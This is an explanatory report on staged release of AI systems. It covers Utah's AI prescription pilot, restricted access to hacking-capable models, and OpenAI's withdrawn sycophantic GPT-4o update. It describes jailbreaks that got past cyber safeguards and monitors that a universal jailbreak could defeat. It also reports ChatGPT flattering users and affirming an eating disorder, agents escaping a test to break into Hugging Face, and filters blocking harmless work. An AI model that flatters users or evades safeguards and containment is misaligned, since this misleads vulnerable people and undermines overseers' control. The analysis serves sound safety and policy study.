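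On 18 June, the board discussed forming a working group with the AI office. One member said the discussion had started with how to use AI rather than whether to use it, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). The office's director, Zach Boyd, later told Fierce Healthcare that a joint group was in place.

The agreement, signed in October 2025, was due to run for 12 months and could be extended once by up to 12 more. Doctronic wants to add drugs, including injections for diabetes, once it has shown that the system is safe. In her commentary *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, warned of such "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to an accepted product with less scrutiny than the original received.

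Utah has already approved an AI that goes beyond renewals and writes first prescriptions for acne creams. The company Nolla Health describes the system in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, they review each day's prescriptions after the AI issues them, and later they check a weekly sample.

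If reviewers found no serious errors in the first stage, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. That risk is easier to accept for an acne cream than for a blood thinner. However, Nolla's AI must also assess the condition from photographs, while Doctronic's continues a treatment that a clinician chose.

### Who is responsible for a mistake

The agreement preserves patients' right to sue Doctronic and requires the company to cover claims against the state offices that arise from the pilot. But when the office reviewed Doctronic's public terms of service, it found a statement that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also denied any doctor–patient relationship and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater.

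The agreement could therefore have given a patient a right that the company tried to take away in its own terms. The office asked Doctronic to delete the malpractice clause and not to apply the limit to renewals in the pilot. The state later listed updated terms among the changes.

Normally, the doctor who signs a prescription is legally responsible for it. Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not worked out whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility, mostly because nobody has asked them to. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

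Liability also affects what the state can learn from the pilot. Complaints and lawsuits reveal some harms that routine reports miss. If patients believe they have no claim, fewer will come forward, and the pilot will look safer than it is.

### Waiving the law or testing within it

Utah can waive its own laws but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises the question of whether the product is a medical device that needs Food and Drug Administration (FDA) permission. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that neither state nor federal law technically allows an AI to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene in Doctronic's pilot. Doctronic therefore depends on the FDA's decision not to intervene, which a later administration could reverse.

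The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would address this gap. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, it would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years.

Boyd's argument for Utah's scheme also supports the federal bill. He says that a rule may block an AI product simply because the people who wrote it never imagined one, and that a supervised trial can show whether the rule still serves its purpose. With a formal waiver, a company like Doctronic would also know its legal position, which it can't learn from the FDA's silence.

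Critics see such waivers as deregulation, and the ten-year limit is the best evidence for that view. Doctronic's first two phases cover 1,250 patients, which a popular service could reach within months. A waiver that lasts for years after the test has produced its results simply gives the company a different rule. The objection would be much weaker if each waiver ended automatically unless the company had published results that met targets set in advance.

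The European Union's AI Act keeps more of the law in place during a test. Article 57 requires each member state to provide at least one AI sandbox, where a company tests its product for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authorities. The authorities can suspend the test if it reveals serious risks that the company cannot adequately reduce. A company that follows the plan and official guidance in good faith avoids fines under the Act, but it remains liable for any damage to others.

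Articles 60 and 61 set conditions for testing certain high-risk systems in real use outside a sandbox. An authority must approve the plan. The test can last six months and can be extended for six more. Participants must give informed consent and may withdraw at any time. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the AI's decisions.

Utah's pilot has some of the same protections as Article 60, including consent and access to a doctor. Reversibility would be harder to provide. In phase one, a doctor can stop a renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, a doctor can cancel the remaining supply but cannot undo the doses a patient has already taken. The comparison is inexact because Article 60 was written for uses such as hiring and credit, and medical devices have separate rules for clinical studies.

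The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, runs a scheme called AI Live Testing that offers no general waiver from existing rules. The FCA helps firms that are ready to use an AI system with real customers work out how to test and monitor it, but the firms remain responsible for meeting those rules. The scheme suits a bank that can lawfully use AI but is unsure how to show that it treats customers fairly.

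The FCA's approach could have accommodated only the first phase of Utah's pilot, in which a licensed doctor makes the final decision on every renewal. This is because the later phases depend on the AI doing something that state law otherwise leaves to licensed clinicians.

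## Limited release of AI models with strong hacking abilities

Utah's officials set the stages of its prescription pilot, but developers of general-purpose AI models have mostly set their own. The best-known early case is GPT-2, a model that did little more than write plausible text. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but released only the smallest version, because it feared that people would use the full one to produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August. The full model followed in November, after OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

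Each of those stages gave everyone a weaker model. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI instead gave very strong models to only a few organisations, because the models could find and exploit flaws in software. These models are also easier to withdraw than GPT-2, which people could download and keep. They run on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control, so the developer can switch one off within hours, but it can't recall attack code that the model has already written.

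Iterative deployment is the doctrine that grew out of GPT-2's release. Its supporters argue that developers cannot foresee everything people will do with a model, so they have to learn from real use, which no laboratory can reproduce. They also argue that releasing models in small steps gives the public, companies and governments time to adapt before stronger models arrive. OpenAI writes in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), "We learn the most by putting these systems into the world carefully".

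That argument is strongest when early mistakes are small and the developer can correct them. With a model that can break into computer networks, one early mistake might do damage that outweighs what the developer learns from it. Frazier and Reslan (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, call the approach "at times, controversial", even though Reslan works on product policy at OpenAI.

### Claude Mythos Preview

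In early April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations but not to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a "head start" on repairing their software before attackers had a similar model.

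Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month or so. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Its staff considered the model's false positive rate (the share of reported bugs that turn out not to be real) better than that of human testers. The update gives no figure for a different kind of false positive, harmless requests blocked by a safety layer.

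Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of the flaws it reported as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were in fact high or critical. At that rate, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would be high or critical.

Repairs were much slower. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers and could confirm patches for 75, though it thought it had missed some. Several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic normally keeps a flaw confidential for up to 90 days, so one reported on 22 May might have remained unpatched until 20 August. It released Fable 5, a public model with similar underlying abilities, on 9 June. Defenders therefore had about two months before that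 release, too short for many of these repairs, and Fable 5's filters had to protect the software that was still unpatched.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. New partners first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, but neither update describes how Anthropic monitored their use of the model.

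That is a sensible way to choose defenders, but it does little to test safety layers. Defenders need a model with few restrictions to get a head start, because hacking filters block searches for flaws. To test the filters, partners would have to work with the version the public will get. Anthropic wrote on 2 June that it had yet to develop the safeguards for a general release, so the partners cannot have tested the finished safeguards.

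Fable 5 came out a week later. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Fortune (2026) that the main reason was greater confidence in the safeguards. Much of that confidence presumably came from red teaming. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK's AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Neither Penn's explanation nor the update of 2 June gives a standard the safeguards had to meet, so outsiders cannot tell what changed in that week.

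### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI chose to admit many more people and check who they were. It introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and began expanding it in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses their most sensitive abilities.

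OpenAI argues that deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves is neither practical nor appropriate. It prefers objective criteria, such as identity checks, which it hopes to automate over time. A small company that would never appear on Anthropic's list could qualify this way. However, confirming who someone is reveals little about what they intend to do.

By May the scheme had three levels. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a request for code that exploits a published flaw. The standard GPT-5.5 refuses. The version for verified defenders writes the code but will not use it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group as a preview, builds a tool for attacking the live site and tests it on a local copy. The example request doesn't mention who owns the site, so OpenAI relies heavily on its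 vetting to prevent attacks on other people's systems.

OpenAI says GPT-5.5-Cyber is meant to be more willing than GPT-5.5 to do security work, but not much more capable. The preview therefore limited who could get an exemption from the safety layers, much like the exemptions for biologists. Some blocks still apply to verified defenders, including those on stealing passwords and deploying malware. OpenAI also monitors for misuse, and it may limit access for customers whose data it does not keep, because it can see less of what they do. From 1 June, individuals who used the most permissive models had to protect their accounts against phishing.

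The May announcement contains more praise from partners than results. Testers had used GPT-5.5-Cyber to confirm serious flaws, and OpenAI promised to publish the details later. OpenAI expects to widen access as its monitoring and its checks on identity and approved uses improve, but it sets no target for any of them.

Exempting experts from the standard filters reduces the harm from false alarms, but it also makes false alarms harder to measure. Security professionals are probably the people these filters most often block by mistake, and they are well placed to explain why a request was harmless. Once exempt, they stop encountering many of those blocks.

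### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the order directed federal agencies to set up a framework under which companies could voluntarily let the government examine powerful new models for up to 30 days before a wider release.

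Before the agencies had finished the framework, the government turned to export controls. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Quartz reports that the company had about 90 minutes' warning.

The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not force the recall of a product available to hundreds of millions of people. It said that applying that standard to everyone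 would essentially stop releases of new leading models.

Anthropic then checked whether other models could do the same. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. This control is useful because a jailbreak adds little danger if it unlocks only what an attacker can already get elsewhere. But the results are direct evidence only about the flaws in Amazon's report. It matters more whether this method would also have unlocked harder tasks, and Anthropic says the method exposed none of the model's unique hacking abilities. Anthropic also says the government's letter gave no details of the concern.

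Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first criterion gets the lowest grade, whatever its other scores. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's method would probably have received that grade. Anthropic has an interest in such a result, so an independent body would be a better judge.

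To resolve the dispute, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic argued, the company made its product less useful for little gain in safety. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

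The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) calls the arrangement a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, with staff to help the testers. It also invited outside security researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5.

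### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company limited access to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Quartz put the number of partners at 20. Roytburg and Nolan report that OpenAI sent the government names and received feedback. According to The Information, chief executive Sam Altman had told staff that this was the best way to reach a wide release quickly.

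OpenAI used this preview partly to test whether its safety layers constrained misuse while letting legitimate users finish normal work without needless refusals or delays. The model is trained to refuse prohibited hacking requests, and classifiers check its answers as it writes them. In higher-risk cases, the system may pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. Suspicious activity can also lead to a review of the user's other conversations.

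The public release followed on 9 July, 13 days later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the flagship model's hacking safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. In *GPT-5.6*, the commentator thezvi quotes the main points of the preview's system card, and none of them mentions this stricter blocking. OpenAI may have tightened the filters during the preview, or it may only have given them more prominence.

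The tenfold figure is hard to interpret without a false alarm rate. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can disrupt harmless work and plans to reduce the disruption. Users can retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

In its account of the safeguards, OpenAI credits specific improvements to red teams but none to the preview partners. Four private organisations began attacking the system on 3 June and continued for more than a month. They could see the reviewing model's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts, which a real attacker could not. The UK's AISI had similar access and found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks it was told about, but AISI expects further testing to turn up similar ones.

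OpenAI's automated search also produced a universal jailbreak, which OpenAI tested on a set of hacking tasks. With blocking off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its performance. The jailbreaks that Cunningham and colleagues tested, by contrast, had made Claude Opus 4 much less accurate. With the safeguards on, OpenAI's jailbroken model solved 10.0% of the tasks at first and none after OpenAI's fixes, though the latter result applies only to this jailbreak.

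On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biology examples but only 80.6% of the hacking ones. OpenAI argues, much as Sharma and colleagues did for weapons, that a serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of steps, so an attacker would need to evade the safeguards repeatedly. A universal jailbreak removes much of this protection, because wording that gets past the monitor once may get past it at every step.

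The government's role in the wider release is disputed. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that OpenAI got permission after CAISI did more testing and company experts met officials. A White House official replied that companies do not need such permission and that the government had granted none.

### What vetted partners can test

A group of 20 partners can reveal a lot about false alarms. If each sent 2,500 legitimate requests and the filters wrongly blocked 1% of them, the developer would have 500 false alarms to study. The partners would know what they were trying to do and have good reason to complain. The rate might differ among the general public, because beginners and small firms make different requests, but the examples would still show which kinds of legitimate work the filters tend to block.

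The same group would reveal very little about misuse. If one customer in 1,000 would try to misuse the model, a random group of 20 would have only about a 2% chance of including one. OpenAI's partners were also organisations it already trusted, and it had told the government that they were taking part. The preview was therefore almost certain to pass without misuse, whether or not the filters worked.

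Account monitoring has the same problem, because a developer can't tell whether it works if there is nothing to detect. The developer could give a red team some of the preview's accounts without telling the staff who review alerts. This would test whether the monitoring distinguishes attackers from legitimate security researchers, whose requests can look very similar.

Trusted organisations can still test for misuse, but only if they try to break the product, as Amazon's researchers did, rather than just using it for their own work.

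Anthropic has also made limited access permanent. It still offers the strongest Mythos model only to vetted organisations, while the public gets Fable. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos customers must by default let the company keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Even if these customers went years without misusing Mythos, that would not show that Fable's filters can stop a criminal.

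### Voluntary screening or licensing

OpenAI accepted the government's request but said that this kind of screening should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including defenders. Iterative deployment is also meant to draw lessons from wide use, which 20 partners cannot provide. But OpenAI had already chosen limited previews for its more permissive hacking models, so its objection is mainly to the government's role in deciding who gets access to a general model.

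The White House official told Axios that the June order bars mandatory licensing and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". But Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was creating a "backdoor licensing regime" (Roytburg and Nolan). In October, an analysis in Lawfare also described the arrangement as licensing in practice.

The critics' argument that companies had little choice that summer is the stronger one. OpenAI agreed to the preview two weeks after the government forced its closest rival to withdraw two models, so refusing would have been risky. Critics also point out that there were no published criteria and no appeals process. Without published criteria, a developer cannot know which test results would be good enough, and the public cannot tell whether officials treat companies equally.

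Anthropic's position differs from OpenAI's. It objected to the export controls of 12 June but wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, under a law with a fair and transparent process. For either company, 30 days of early access would probably give testers enough time to find serious weaknesses, since AISI often needed only hours, but fixing them may take longer. AISI still expected to find more jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 after several rounds of repairs.

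On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The companies had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the employees thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

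Iterative deployment offers little guidance if even the smallest useful release is too dangerous. Anthropic responded that keeping a model inside the company instead of releasing it does not make it safe. The break-in at Hugging Face supports that view, because the agents responsible escaped from one of OpenAI's own tests. An internal model may also have access to the company's code and research computers, where a mistake could affect later models.

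Holding a model back also does not stop competitors from building a similar one. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. Twenty-four days later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of hacking ability while using about a third as much output text.

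## The ChatGPT update that users liked and OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 preview began with about 20 partners. In April 2025, by contrast, the company released a ChatGPT update to all users over two days. The update changed the personality of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and OpenAI considered the change too subtle to announce. ChatGPT began to flatter people, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short account from 29 April, put the number of users at 500 million a week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation three days later.

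Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its users more than the facts justify. It can be factual, as when a model accepts a user's wrong answer to a sum. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also describes social sycophancy, in which the model affirms the user's actions or self-image. Social sycophancy is harder to detect because a question about, say, a quarrel with a friend has no established correct answer to compare with the model's response.

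The updated GPT-4o paid users compliments and, according to OpenAI, also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that when a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, ChatGPT wrote some that celebrated hunger.

| Date (2025) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the rollout |
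| Friday 25 April | The rollout reaches all users |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Staff monitor early use and feedback, and by Sunday they see that the model is not behaving as intended |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changes the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | OpenAI publishes its first account |
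| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its second account |

### What OpenAI checked before the launch

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each one, staff tested many small changes separately, then combined them and evaluated the result. Training ended with reinforcement learning, guided by several reward signals that scored the model's answers.

The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

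The combined model then went through four kinds of check:

- Offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good.
- Safety tests looked mostly for direct harm by malicious users, with some questions about suicide and health. A user who receives too much praise isn't malicious, so most of these tests did not apply.
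- Expert testers talked to the model at length. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it.

OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' impressions should outweigh good test results and satisfied users. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

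No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. The gap was foreseeable, since OpenAI's statement of how its models should behave discourages sycophancy and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

Such a test need not be expensive. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared 102 models using only 60 opening messages. For each of 30 decisions, one message came from a user leaning towards one option and another from a user leaning towards the alternative. If one user is inclined to put their savings into shares and an otherwise identical user is inclined to keep them in the bank, a model that doesn't flatter should raise much the same arguments with both. AIDX used the same principle when it changed one attribute of a job seeker and compared the answers. OpenAI could have run pairs like these on both the update and the version it was replacing,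 and checked whether flattery had increased.

### How ratings can teach a model to flatter

Suppose a user asks whether to leave a job and open a café. An accurate answer warns that the rent would use up most of the likely income. A flattering one calls the plan brave and encourages the user to go ahead. Among people who rate these answers, 60% approve of the accurate one and 80% of the flattering one. A second reward signal, which scores accuracy and helpfulness, gives the accurate answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.7.

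The total reward is R = (1 − w)P + wA, where P is the score for accuracy and helpfulness, A is the approval rate and w is the weight on ratings. In a common form of reinforcement learning, full training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(d/β). Here d is the difference in their rewards, and β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.02, the results are:

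| Weight on ratings | Reward for accurate answer | Reward for flattering answer | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.7% |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.72 | 12% |
| 40% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 73% |

These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its real weights, but they show how a modest change in weighting can have a large effect. Flattery scores higher once the weight passes one third, even though nobody has decided that the model should flatter. The model may then flatter people on other subjects too, because agreement earns approval in many kinds of conversation.

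Timing makes the problem worse, because the user rates the answer within seconds but may not find out for a year that the café loses money. In its first account of what went wrong, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

People do prefer flattery, though probably less strongly than in this example. In two experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than answers that did not take their side.

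### The same feedback in training, approval and monitoring

The A/B test could not independently check this training. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on thumbs ratings whether or not its answers have improved. The training and the test overlapped, much as Yang's LLM judges did.

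A larger A/B test would not have helped. If approval rose from 70% to 72% with 10,000 ratings in each group, the increase would almost certainly be real, but the new version could still give worse advice. Developers do need to know whether people like a new version, but they can't determine from approval alone whether it is good for those people.

User feedback failed as a training signal because it rewarded flattery, and as a launch criterion because it measured the same preference again. But it worked as a warning after the full release, when users' complaints helped OpenAI recognise within two days what its internal checks had missed.

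Complaints probably exposed the problem when ratings didn't because users can quote a bad answer and explain what is wrong with it. They can also post examples publicly for others to try to reproduce. If one user in 100 gets an alarming answer, average approval hardly changes, but among 500 million users, 5 million people might report it.

OpenAI concluded that real use reveals subtle problems, such as changes in tone, that its tests may miss. The episode supports this argument for iterative deployment. The speed of the rollout is harder to defend, because everyone had the update by the second day, before OpenAI had time to learn from complaints. A first stage of 1% would have included about 5 million people a week, probably enough to reveal the flattery before it reached the other 99%.

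The alarm was also a reaction to a sudden change. Restoring the earlier GPT-4o removed the excessive sycophancy, but OpenAI later acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Users accustomed to that version had no milder one to compare it with.

### What OpenAI changed

In its second account, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a launch based on testers' impressions, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, improve its offline and A/B tests, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Willison (2025), who had found the first account "relatively thin", compared the second to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails.

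The new blocking rule addresses April's mistake by giving testers' doubts formal weight. OpenAI did not say how serious a doubt must be to block a launch, or who decides. A rule like this is easier to follow just after an embarrassing failure than when a launch is urgent and the numbers look good.

OpenAI also planned an optional "alpha" stage in which users could try some updates and comment on them before launch. Their comments should be more detailed than ratings, but the volunteers may be less vulnerable than the people flattery could harm most.

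In its first account, OpenAI also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help with the café, where the user eventually discovers the truth, but it may not help when flattery remains pleasant. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran five studies with 3,075 participants, one lasting three weeks. At the end of those three weeks, participants were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic AI as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social interactions. Given a choice of response styles, a majority preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. Such users might report high long-term satisfaction with the chatbot while their social lives got worse.

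### Harms that users do not report

The complaints in April 2025 came from people who could see that something was wrong. But if an answer confirms a delusion, a person losing touch with reality may find it helpful and may even give it a thumbs-up.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published in October, estimated how many users show signs of distress in a given week:

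| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (an abnormally elevated mood) | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The categories overlap. In the suicide row, the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The figures do not show that ChatGPT caused the distress, which exists in any large population, or that it responded badly.

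These estimates are also uncertain, because detecting rare conditions is difficult. Suppose a detector finds 90% of users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. If 700 in a million users had such signs, the detector would flag 630 of them and about 1,000 others. Counting the flags would give a rate of 0.16%, more than double the true rate of 0.07%. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can significantly change its estimates.

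Even so, a small pilot could miss a rare problem. If 0.07% of users are affected, a random group of 1,000 has about a 50% chance of including none of them (0.9993 to the power of 1,000). A developer would need about 4,300 users for a 95% chance of including at least one. Among 500 million weekly users, the same rate would mean 350,000 people.

An A/B test can include vulnerable users and still fail to detect harm to them. In a test with 100,000 people in each group, about 70 in each group might show signs of psychosis or mania. If the new version raised the share of them who get a harmful answer from 10% to 20%, the count would rise from 7 to 14. That difference could easily be due to chance, and it would be too small to notice in an average over all 100,000.

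OpenAI therefore also tests models on conversations they are likely to handle badly. This makes sense for rare harms, since the developer doesn't have to wait for a vulnerable person to join a pilot. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, analysing the model's responses and rating their safety. On over 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, an automated grader judged that 92% of the updated GPT-5's answers complied with OpenAI's guidelines, up from 27% for the previous GPT-5. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models.

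The rise to 92% probably overstates the improvement in care. OpenAI used the same detailed guidelines to teach the model and to track its performance, so a mistake in the guidelines could affect both. Clinicians found a less dramatic improvement, though against a different baseline, with 39% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in mental health conversations. Their ratings are also uncertain, since they agreed on only 71–77% of answers.

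### Why safeguards can weaken in long conversations

ChatGPT has several safety layers to protect people in distress. OpenAI trains the model to respond with empathy and refer people to crisis lines, classifiers block some harmful answers, and ChatGPT reminds users to take breaks during long sessions. These layers apply to all uses of ChatGPT, since someone who came for help with homework may start to talk about suicide.

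OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published in August, acknowledged that these safeguards are sometimes less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide but, after many messages, give an answer that its training should prevent. OpenAI says parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. This is likely because the model bases each answer on the whole conversation, so after 200 messages the earlier exchanges, including its own agreement with the user, can outweigh what it learned from shorter examples.

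A longer conversation would carry more risk even if the safeguards stayed equally strong. Suppose the model has a 0.1% chance of giving a harmful answer to each message. The chance of at least one harmful answer is then about 1% in a 10-message conversation and about 26% in a 300-message conversation. If the chance per message rises to 0.5% after the first 100 messages, the total for 300 messages reaches about 67%. Tests that stop after 10 messages would not detect that rise. Replays of past conversations can include long ones, but each replay usually tests only one new answer.

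In October 2025, OpenAI said that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. Testing long conversations is a clear improvement on testing short ones, though a failure rate of up to 5% would be serious if it applied to people in crisis. We can't assume the same rate in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose the conversations for their difficulty.

Risk can also build up across separate conversations. In 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which give the model relevant context from earlier conversations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, the summaries improved safe responses by 39% in tests involving suicide and self-harm and by 52% in tests involving harm to others. They averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors, and a wrong summary could affect many later answers.

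OpenAI also checked whether users preferred everyday answers written with or without the summaries, and found no meaningful difference. User preference is a good measure here because the question was whether a safety layer made ordinary conversations less useful.

### What experiments show about flattery

Several controlled studies since the rollback have measured how common sycophancy is and how it affects people. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on personal questions, including 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be at fault in every case, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time on average.

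The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Half used a version that endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did, and half used one that did not flatter. On a seven-point scale, the flattered participants rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did, and their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was about half a point lower. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants in the version published in *Science*.

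These results are good evidence that flattery affects people's judgement straight after a conversation. They don't show whether fewer people actually apologised. They also compare two kinds of AI, so they don't show whether a typical chatbot leaves people worse off than having no chatbot.

Conlon and Schwardmann included a group that had no chat. Their 1,500 participants first said which way they were leaning, then made decisions on topics such as investments, forecasts and gifts to strangers. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial view than against it. Yet participants who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using it than those who had no chat. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to drive them further apart.

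A more sycophantic version weakened this effect but did not leave participants further apart than if they had not chatted at all. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people extract useful information from the chatbot and discount some of its flattery. Opinions moved closer together when the chatbot stated more objective facts. That may explain why the result differs from the one for personal conflicts, where the model is given only one side and has few facts to add.

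Flattery can still mislead people on questions of fact. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. A popular chatbot's default behaviour made them more confident without bringing them closer to the rule.

Warning people about flattery offers partial protection. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians (2026)* simulated perfectly rational users who grew increasingly sure of a false belief as a chatbot agreed with them. This happened much less often to simulated users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic, but it still happened to some. The informed users quickly became suspicious if the chatbot flattered them too much. Real people are less consistent than these simulations, but the result fits the events of April 2025, when an extremely flattering version of ChatGPT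 drew complaints that a milder one might have avoided.

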